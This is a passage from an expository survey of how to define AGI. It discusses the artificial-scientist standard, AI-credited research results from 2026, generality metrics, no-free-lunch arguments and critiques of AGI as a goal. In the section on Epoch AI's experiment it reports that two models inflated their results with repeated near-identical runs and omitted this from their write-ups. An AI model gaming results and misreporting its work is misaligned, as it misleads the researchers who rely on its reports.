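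The system first has to choose a question, which requires motives. The heater problem reduces each harvest by about 20 kg, while the fungus could reduce it by at most 6 kg, so a system that values tomatoes will study the heater. One that valued knowledge of plant diseases would study the fungus, and one with no motives would have no reason to prefer either to counting the pots. A ranking of outcomes is enough of a motive, even if the owner supplied it and the system has no feelings.

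Nobody has told the system to investigate the heater or explained how to do it. Autonomy means it plans the work itself and carries on when a sensor fails. Agency means it can both read the records and act on the greenhouse, by opening a valve or moving a pot.

The system's first hypothesis is that warmth harms the plants. But the heater also dries the soil, so every plant near it is both warm and dry, and the records fit either explanation. The system gives half the plants in each group extra water to test whether warmth or dryness is responsible.

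| Average yield | Normal water | Extra water |
|---|---|---|
| Near the heater | 2.0 kg | 2.9 kg |
| Away from the heater | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg |

Extra water recovers 0.9 kg of the missing 1 kg, so dry soil caused most of the loss. The system revises its hypothesis so that warmth explains at most the remaining 0.1 kg. *The Artificial Scientist* argues for experiment using the example of adding and multiplying. Someone who has seen only that 2 and 2 give 4 can't tell which operation produced the 4, but can find out by trying 2 and 3, because adding gives 5 and multiplying gives 6.

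The system could now water the plants and stop investigating, or it could try a shade screen on ten of them. It estimates a 20% chance that the screen increases the yield by 1 kg a plant and an 80% chance that it reduces the yield by 0.5 kg a plant. The expected effect on this harvest is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 kg. But if the screen works, all 40 plants can have one later, so the trial also adds an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8 kg to each future harvest. The trial therefore makes sense only if at least one more harvest will follow this one.

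Bennett adds that an artificial scientist must be able to do all the tasks that textbooks divide into separate fields. In the greenhouse, predicting a yield is regression, recognising the fungus is classification, and arranging the trial is planning. A program that did only one of these might be a good tool for a scientist, but it would not be an artificial scientist.

### Answers that nobody has yet

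Developers can train for a test if they can guess what will be on it, which is a problem for most definitions that rely on tests. Research can avoid this problem because if nobody knows the answer to a question, no training data can contain it, and a system that finds the answer can't have memorised it. On this view, science is adaptation to what is unknown to everyone, not just to the system. This is the best reason to define AGI as an artificial scientist rather than, for example, an artificial accountant.

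Novelty alone doesn't show much adaptation. A program that tests ten million compounds against a protein may find a new drug by exhaustive search but would be useless for anything else. A new result may also be very similar to a published one. To judge a discovery as evidence of general intelligence, we need to know how the system reached it and how many other kinds of problem it could have handled.

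Another difficulty is that most people are not scientists. Bennett could answer that people can be able to adapt as generally as a scientist without working as one. Someone who moves a bulb to another lamp to find out whether the bulb or the lamp is broken has planned and performed a useful experiment. Read this way, the standard is close to ordinary human adaptability, and the word "scientist" adds little. If the experiments must be useful to a scientific field, the standard excludes most adults. The survey doesn't specify which reading applies. The looser reading is better for defining general intelligence, for the same reason that minimal AGI is better than full AGI.

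### Communities, robots and the human yardstick

Scientists also rarely work alone. They use instruments built by others and rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes, so comparing a lone machine with a lone person leaves out much of what makes science reliable. Since Bennett's account of adaptability covers the whole system, a laboratory full of agents could count as one scientist. But if the system also includes the staff who choose the problems and check the results, it is no longer artificial. In a fair comparison, the machine and the person would both have the published literature and ordinary equipment, but neither would have a colleague to do the thinking for them.

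A machine can be a scientist without being general. *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that studied the genetics of baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions occurred in yeast but not which genes were responsible. Adam's software proposed candidate genes and chose experiments to test them. Its robotic equipment grew yeast strains lacking those genes and measured their growth, and the software used the measurements to judge its hypotheses. King and colleagues confirmed the conclusions by hand.

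Adam planned and performed useful experiments more than a decade before ChatGPT. It could not have studied tomatoes, or most other questions about yeast, unless its builders had reprogrammed it. It meets the experimental part of Bennett's definition but does not adapt as generally as a scientist, which the definition also requires. The definition therefore depends mostly on generality, which is harder to measure than the ability to experiment.

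Bennett criticises definitions based on human-level performance as anthropocentric and hard to quantify, but the same criticism applies to his own definition, which compares machines with a human scientist. Scientists differ, so someone still has to specify which one the machine must match on every task.

Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at the University of Tübingen, and co-authors suggest a way to avoid using humans as the standard. They want to translate aims of science such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can calculate and that don't depend on human psychology. Surprise, for example, could be the distance between what a system predicted and what it observed. That measure would need some refinement, because random static would always score as surprising even though a system can learn nothing from it. Objectives of this kind could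 supply the motives that Bennett requires, but they don't determine how much curiosity or understanding makes a system general, and comparison with people is still the most obvious way to set that threshold.

### Could a machine of 1911 find general relativity?

*The Artificial Scientist* discusses winning a Nobel Prize as a test for AGI. A prize would show that other scientists valued the work, but committees often wait many years to award one, and they reward a particular discovery rather than the ability to make others in unrelated fields.

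Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for AGI. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive a theory like general relativity, Albert Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of space and time, which he completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

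This test is appealing because the examiner knows the answer and the system has never seen it. The examiner can also check a proposed theory against facts known at the time. For example, astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit drifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, and general relativity explains the difference.

The 1911 cut-off date gives the system more help than it seems to. That year Einstein published a paper arguing that gravity bends light, based on the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. A system trained on everything up to December 1911 would have the question and one of the main clues, while a system with a cut-off of 1904 would not even have special relativity. The necessary geometry already existed, but Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to guide him to it. In 1913 the two published a version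 of the theory with the wrong equations, and an examiner would have to decide whether a system that produced only that version had passed.

Failing Hassabis's test would prove little, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and did not find the theory. Passing it would be very strong evidence that a system could form a new theory in physics, but weak evidence that it could do experiments, since Einstein did not need to run any to find the theory. The test therefore sets a very high standard for one part of a scientist's work and leaves out other parts that Adam could already do in 2009.

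Running the test would also be difficult. Today's models learn from huge amounts of text, and much less survives from before 1911, so a date-limited model might fail because it had too little training data. Einstein had read far less than any such model, so on Chollet's definition, needing more text would be a fair reason to give the model a lower score. The developers would have to keep out later material, such as a modern preface in a scanned book, and write prompts that don't reveal the theory. They could reduce the role of luck by testing the approach on several discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, each with its own cut-off date.

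*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect language models to fail at scientific discovery. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. According to Zahavy, language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in many examples) and are quickly mastering deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain the facts). The paper uses general relativity as its case study because Einstein had so little data in which to find a pattern. If Zahavy is right, giving a model more old books would not help much.

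Zahavy's paper dates from January 2026. Several research results from later in the year bear on it, and on Bennett's standard more generally.

### Who did the research?

Discoveries credited to AI can involve very different divisions of labour between the AI and human researchers. For Bennett's definition, it matters who chose the question, who planned the work and who ran the experiments.

| Project | Chose the question | Planned the work | Ran the experiments |
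|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace problem, 2026 | Mathematicians, decades ago | A Claude model | None needed |
| Enzymes with DNA repeats, 2026 | Anthropic's scientists | Claude agents, with a disputed amount of guidance | Claude agents searched databases |
| Protein binders, 2026 | Anthropic's scientists | Claude, from a long protocol | Outside laboratories |
| New training method, 2026 | Epoch AI, a research group | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | The same models, on computers |
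| Yeast genes, 2009 | Adam's builders | Adam | Adam |

People chose the question in every case. This may reflect how companies use these systems more than what the systems could do, because hardly anyone gives a system a large budget without assigning it a task.

### Mathematics

The invariant subspace problem is the clearest example of AI answering a question that nobody could answer before. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. When a globe turns, most lines through its centre move, but the axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, has a smaller closed invariant subspace. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no such subspace, but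 only in a broader class of spaces.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem by giving an operator on Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) sets out the evidence. Anthropic credits the argument to an internal Claude model, and its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt a version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and it passed three separate proof checkers.

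A checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so Go Check Yourself confirmed that the Lean version was about Hilbert space. As a control, the auditors removed the condition that the subspace must be closed, which makes the statement false, and the proof no longer passed. The model can't have copied an accepted answer, because there was none, and two papers from 2023 had argued for the opposite conclusion.

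Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows more clearly how people and models share the work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the problem. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. A researcher who can't answer the assigned question and finds a nearby one within reach is setting priorities, and Claude did something similar.

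Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of its own finding and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". Doctoral students often need encouragement too, so needing it hardly disqualifies a system. But deciding when to continue and when to give up is part of the autonomy that Bennett requires.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of Lean. In July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial transformation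 can be reversed. Because an expert worked with the model on both problems, they provide weaker evidence than the invariant subspace result of what a model can do without an expert.

These results are hard to describe as repetition of the training data. They are also some evidence against Zahavy's argument, because coming up with an operator that generations of specialists had missed seems to take invention as well as deduction. Zahavy could reply that the problem stated exactly what to look for, whereas Einstein had no such specification, and that a system could test each attempt by logic. Mathematics as a whole has this advantage over the natural sciences, where a consistent hypothesis can still be false and testing it can take months in a laboratory.

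### A pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a biology laboratory and its first discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes Claude as working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was also first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Copies of Claude then surveyed the DNA around the genes for these enzymes, using a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. In some unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, they found a new family of the enzymes next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200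 letters long.

How Claude found the repeats is more interesting than the scale of the search. An ordinary search program sorts DNA by features its programmers chose in advance and misses anything else. Yoon and colleagues report, based on the session transcripts, that Claude read the DNA sequences directly and recognised that the repeats were atypical. Scientists often find questions by noticing oddities that nobody asked about, and Adam could not have done this.

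The dispute is over how independently Claude made the discovery. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't read them.

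These two doubts are separate. If the Copenhagen work had reached the model, the discovery would not show that it could cope with something unknown. Anthropic denies that this happened, although outsiders can't easily check. If the model found the repeats without that work, coming second would not matter, because scientists often make the same discovery independently. The doubt about guidance remains in either case. Transcripts can show that Claude was the first to mention the repeats in a session, but a person who already suspected where to look could have influenced the instructions. Publishing every prompt, including those for failed searches, would do much to settle this doubt.

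The function of the system was still unknown in early October. An artificial scientist would next have to propose what the repeats do, design an experiment that could disprove that hypothesis, and revise the hypothesis afterwards. This corresponds to the point in the greenhouse when the system had noticed the poor yields near the heater but had not yet watered anything.

### Proteins for outside laboratories to test

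Claude worked on a project to design binders, small proteins that attach firmly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that specialists have usually needed months for each target. Claude chose where on the target to bind, ran existing open-source design programs and screened the candidates. Outside firms made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory.

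Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) were successful binders, with successes for 14 of the 15 targets. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this result. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two of the targets came from very recent competitions, and Claude was required to check that its designs for every target were original.

Claude planned the work less independently than the result might suggest. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, it received a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, which is longer than many scientific papers and could contain a good deal of human expertise. It also had up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously for a 48-hour session.

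Adaptyv Bio, which runs protein design competitions, wrote in its own account of the work that Claude was at least expert-level at coordinating the design tools, and that this was still far from curing diseases. Expert coordination of tools is valuable and a large part of modern biology, but here people had already decided which proteins were worth binding and what would count as a successful experiment.

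Claude can also interpret laboratory results when the instructions are short. In another trial that eWeek describes, it received unformatted instrument files from a contract laboratory and calculated that a compound was 96.4% pure. The laboratory's own figure was 96.33%.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's experiment comes closest to testing the whole cycle. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Epoch compared their best methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

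Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after equal amounts of time. Epoch's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique did not improve performance. They believe Sol's small gain came from copying earlier methods it could see.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method matches the baseline on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points through luck alone. In the transcripts, both models recognised this problem and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. A scientist has to learn cause and effect from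 experiments, and this practice makes lucky scores look like improvements caused by the method.

Later models had probably read the paper, so the task was easier for them and no longer tested invention. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial version of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the same method and gave up after several discouraging experiments. None of them fully matched the original, so Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

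The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because Epoch measured them against a single published success, and researchers abandon many ideas for each one that works. A typical researcher given the same 3,000 hours might also have had no results. To find out, Epoch would need to give several people the same task and computing budget. The misleading write-ups are a more serious failing, because a researcher who has no results can still say so accurately.

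Models have resolved famous problems in mathematics but struggled to improve a training method, probably in part because mistakes in mathematics can be found more quickly and reliably. A proof checker rejects a bad argument within minutes, so a system can try again thousands of times. A training experiment gives a noisy result after hours of computing, and the researcher has to judge how much to trust it. Bennett's requirements concern this kind of experimental work more than mathematics. Some of the gap may also reflect the age of the models, since the mathematical results came partly from newer or unreleased ones.

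### A laboratory without an assignment

A direct test of Bennett's definition would let the system choose its own question. An examiner could give a machine and several human scientists the same laboratory, budget and literature in a field new to all of them, and ask them only to find out something useful. After six months, other laboratories would try to reproduce the results, and specialists who didn't know which were the machine's would judge how much each finding mattered. The examiner would record every human intervention to prevent disputes like the one over the viral DNA.

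The competing systems would then have to move to another field and start again. Adam would fail at that point, if not before. A model that excelled in mathematics might also fail, or it might need only a few weeks with the new equipment. Two fields would be a small sample of those a scientist could learn, but a system that succeeded in five or six unrelated fields would be hard to dismiss as narrow.

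## Whether any intelligence is general

A machine that succeeded in five or six unrelated sciences would be hard to call narrow, but people mean different things by "general". The word can mean that a system does many kinds of task, does them about equally well, or can learn new kinds. Definitions of AGI often leave open which of these they require. Some critics argue that no intelligence, human or artificial, is general at all.

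### Range, evenness and growth

A calculator, a surgeon and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, differ in all three respects.

| | Range of tasks | Evenness across the range | Ability to extend the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Arithmetic only | Almost perfect | None |
| GPT-3 | Nearly anything in text | Poor | Slight, within one session |
| Surgeon | Wide, with many gaps | Poor | Large, over months or years |

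GPT-3 could write a passable news story but usually got five-digit sums wrong. It has a wider range than the surgeon, at least in text, because it could attempt more kinds of writing in more languages. The calculator's abilities are the most even, because it is as reliable at division as at addition. The surgeon may be a bad cook who speaks no Japanese, but could learn either skill, and is the only one of the three who can extend their range very far. Any of them could count as the most general, depending on whether "general" refers to range, evenness or the ability to learn.

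Capability-based definitions mostly measure the range of tasks a system can handle. The "Levels of AGI" grid, for example, separates narrow systems from general ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several cognitive domains and combines the results into a generality score between 0 and 1. Chollet objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a fixed set of tasks, however varied, tests skills and does not directly assess flexibility or generality. His own definition, like Wang's and Bennett's, is mainly about extending the range of tasks a system can handle.

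### Measuring generality apart from ability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to separate how general a system is from how capable it is. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. An assistant that could do every simple task but nothing harder would be general but not very capable.

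Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S.

Capability is the area under a graph of a system's success against task difficulty. Spread is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and grows as the system fails easy tasks while solving hard ones. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and four systems have the same capability.

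| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing below 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the system in the second row, Ψ is 4 + 1 = 5 and M is 8 + 5 = 13, so S is √(26 − 25) = 1. The third row could describe a system that has mastered half the subjects on an exam and knows nothing about the others. The tester doesn't have to know which subjects the system hasn't learned, or even how to divide the exam into subjects, because the gaps show up as failures on easy questions.

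Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to the results of 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series from the C-test. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series built on such steps but missed simple series of other types. Among 496 people tested on 23 mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In one set of simple environments, Q-learning programs had about the same capability as people but were more general.

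The measure depends on the tester's choice of tasks and difficulty scale. If the test contains only sums, graded by their number of digits, a calculator solves everything up to the limit of its display and its generality is infinite. Adding some easy spelling questions would lower it sharply. The measure therefore shows how evenly a system performs over the chosen range of tasks, but not whether that range is wide enough to count as general. The experiments also tested only what the systems could already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the method could be extended to learning, with difficulty depending on how much practice and teaching a task requires, but leave that for later research.

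### No free lunch

The main mathematical argument against general intelligence comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Wolpert first published these results in the 1990s and explains them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Two methods, "Repeat" and "Switch", both predict T on the first day. After that, Repeat predicts the same as the day before and Switch predicts the opposite. The table gives the number of each method's correct predictions in each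 history.

| | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

Repeat and Switch both get 12 out of 24 right, and so do all 128 possible methods, including those that ignore the past. If the task is to get all three days right, each method completes it in exactly one history, so Bennett's ordering by completed tasks can't rank Repeat and Switch either.

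The tie depends on the assumption that all eight histories are equally likely, which means that two tasty breakfasts provide no evidence about the third. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) applies the same assumption to the sky. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green one tomorrow would be just as likely as another blue one. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so these results don't support the common conclusion that no general-purpose learner can exist and that researchers should build a separate one for each domain. The theorems also count only predictions about cases the learner hasn't seen, and the usual versions treat all mistakes as equally bad, but these conditions are less controversial and matter less to the result.

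Suppose instead that one cook, who may be good or bad, makes breakfast on all three days. TTT and NNN then each have a 40% probability, and the other six histories share the remaining 20%. Repeat now gets 74% of its predictions right on average, and Switch gets 26%.

Wolpert describes the equal weighting of problems as a tool for proving things about other cases, not as a claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. He adds that showing that the world is uneven is not enough to justify a particular method. A learner succeeds only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets. For example, if a good cook and a bad cook took turns, the common histories would be TNT and NTN, and Switch would be right 74% of the time.

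Whether one set of assumptions suits many different problems remains an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that it does. Real data are usually compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce much of their pattern, whereas nearly all the data sets that the no-free-lunch theorems average over are not. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, then used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, although the tables had nothing to do with pictures. Language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. A learner that can represent many patterns but prefers simple ones can therefore do well in many fields. Goldblum and colleagues also point out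 that one type of network, the transformer, has replaced specialised methods in one field after another.

A weaker result holds without the equal weighting. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This rules out an intelligence that is good at everything, but not one that is good at most of what our world contains. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that the stronger conclusion would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts our experience of a highly structured world.

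### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then leaving Meta, attacked the idea of general intelligence on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument and Demis Hassabis's reply. LeCun said that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because we can't remember and search enough possible moves. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence".

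Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, which can run any program, because the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

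The Turing machine argument is the weaker part of this reply. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. What people can do with an ordinary lifespan and memory is more relevant. The list of inventions is better evidence, because people learned to design aircraft, which evolution can't have prepared them to do.

LeCun and his co-authors later answered that people can learn only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and feel general because they can't see what they are missing. The fraction is indeed tiny, since even ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, which can be sorted into two groups in about 10³⁰⁸ ways. But almost none of these rules can be described more briefly than by listing every answer, so no learner could work them out from a sample. Failing to learn them doesn't make humans more specialised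 than anything else. Chess is a better example of human specialisation, since it has plenty of structure and machines are much better at it. Echolocation is another, since bats do it far better than we do.

LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree more about which facts matter than about the facts themselves. LeCun's examples show that human ability is uneven and limited, while Hassabis's show how far people can extend the range of things they can do. Someone can consistently hold that people are poor at chess and also very general in their ability to extend that range.

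### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. The measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new skills.

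They reach this proposal by requiring that a goal for AI be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible, in their view, because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. They consider definitions of general intelligence based on human abilities inconsistent, because those abilities aren't general. They say OpenAI's definition can't be assessed, since a tester would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks to cover all the relevant work.

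The charge of inconsistency relies on a very strict reading of "general". We call some doctors general practitioners even though they don't perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about words, and reply that words matter when they name a field's goal. For example, they worry that believing humans are general leads researchers to try to imitate humans. That is a reasonable warning about goals, but it doesn't show that a carefully stated definition of human-level AI contradicts itself.

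SAI is an adaptation-based definition in that it concerns what a system can learn, but it differs from the others.

| Definition | What it measures | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources | None |
| Chollet | New skill relative to built-in knowledge and experience | Human efficiency, for AGI |
| Bennett | Adaptability, including useful experiments | A human scientist |
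| SAI | Speed of learning useful skills | Better than humans at every human task, after learning |

Goldfeder and colleagues say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they reject its use of the word "general" and its comparison with human intelligence. Their own approach still relies partly on that comparison, because a tester has to know how well humans do a task to judge whether a system does it better.

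Speed also differs from efficiency. A program might master a new board game in an hour by playing ten million games against itself, while a person might reach the same standard in a month after 200 games. The program learns much faster but uses 50,000 times as many games, so Chollet's formula could favour the person. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic resource limits in their discussion, but their stated metric is speed, and they welcome learning by self-play.

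Wang would count a new system with hardly any skills as intelligent if it adapted well, even if it never outperformed people at anything. SAI combines adaptation with capability, because it requires the learning to end in superhuman performance. Bennett expects an artificial scientist to decide which experiments are worth doing, whereas SAI leaves the choice of worthwhile tasks to someone else. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude tasks that lack "utility" but do not define the term.

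Proponents of SAI claim that learning speed gives it a clear metric, unlike definitions based on performance. But a system may learn chess quickly and Japanese slowly, so a tester still has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results. These proponents criticize OpenAI's definition for the same difficulty, though testing a sample of unfamiliar tasks would be more manageable than testing all existing work.

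They argue for specialisation because a system with limited energy will do better on a few tasks than on many. In their view, the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as a successful specialist. The argument is sound when tasks have little in common, but when tasks overlap, learning one can help with another, as Spanish helps with Italian. The paper accepts this. The protein binder project suggests another arrangement, in which Claude, a general model, planned the work and ran specialist design programs.

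A machine that could learn to exceed people at any human task would also be extremely general, in the sense that it could extend its range. One copy might learn to fold laundry while another learned about proteins, just as two medical students with the same training may become a surgeon and a psychiatrist. The case for SAI is therefore more an argument against expecting one system to do everything at once than against general intelligence. This reading fits LeCun's remark in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, which is close to what Wang and Chollet mean by intelligence.

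### Should AGI be the goal?

Other critics are more concerned with the effect of AGI on research than with the mathematics of generality. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that definitions of AGI contain choices, often unstated, about what is valuable. OpenAI's Charter, for instance, counts economically valuable work, which would include childcare in a paid nursery but not looking after one's own children. They also cite press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. They think even Legg and Hutter's formula is not neutral, because intelligence, like health, is partly a judgment about which abilities are desirable.

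This criticism is right about the choices, but a definition that contains a value judgment can still be useful. A government that sets a poverty line decides what a decent life requires, and statisticians can then count how many people fall below the line. The sensible response is to state the choice openly so that others can dispute it.

Developers can also rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, a problem Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt". If a hospital buys a general assistant without specifying whether it will book appointments, summarise records or suggest diagnoses, nobody can test it under normal working conditions, because nobody has said what those conditions are. Staff may then discover the gaps only when a patient is waiting. A developer who claims progress on "generality" could be using any of the eight meanings the paper lists in machine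 learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and whether the system has seen similar problems in training.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, and that more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. They consider whether a better definition would solve these problems, and accept that Morris and colleagues have avoided some of them by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. But they think a single goal for the whole field conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the term AGI now attracts too much hype for careful definitions to correct. They are also sceptical of Chollet's ARC tests, which in practice have become another benchmark for companies to compete on.

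The case against AGI as the only goal is strong, since a better weather forecast or a cheaper hearing aid is worth having whether or not it brings general intelligence closer. But that doesn't make AGI a bad concept. A city council can know exactly what "the tallest building in the world" means and decide not to build it. If the field wants one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better aim, but it is even less specific than most definitions of AGI.

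Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, doubts that the term AGI is coherent. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. One reason to share her doubt is that abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines, and a single term for all of them would then be misleading.

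### Clear from afar, vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in June 2026 that a target can be clear from a distance and vague close up. Disagreement about whether we have reached AGI therefore doesn't prove that the term was always meaningless. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* had illustrated the idea with a trip to New York. Friends who live far away can easily agree on the destination and buy tickets, but as they get closer they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show.

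The comparison is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. In 2010, clearly no machine was close to matching people across most intellectual work, so the exact tasks and level hardly mattered. They matter once a system can do many of the tasks but fails at others. Many useful words are like this. "Adult" clearly applies to a woman of forty and not to a child of three, and people argue about it only for teenagers.

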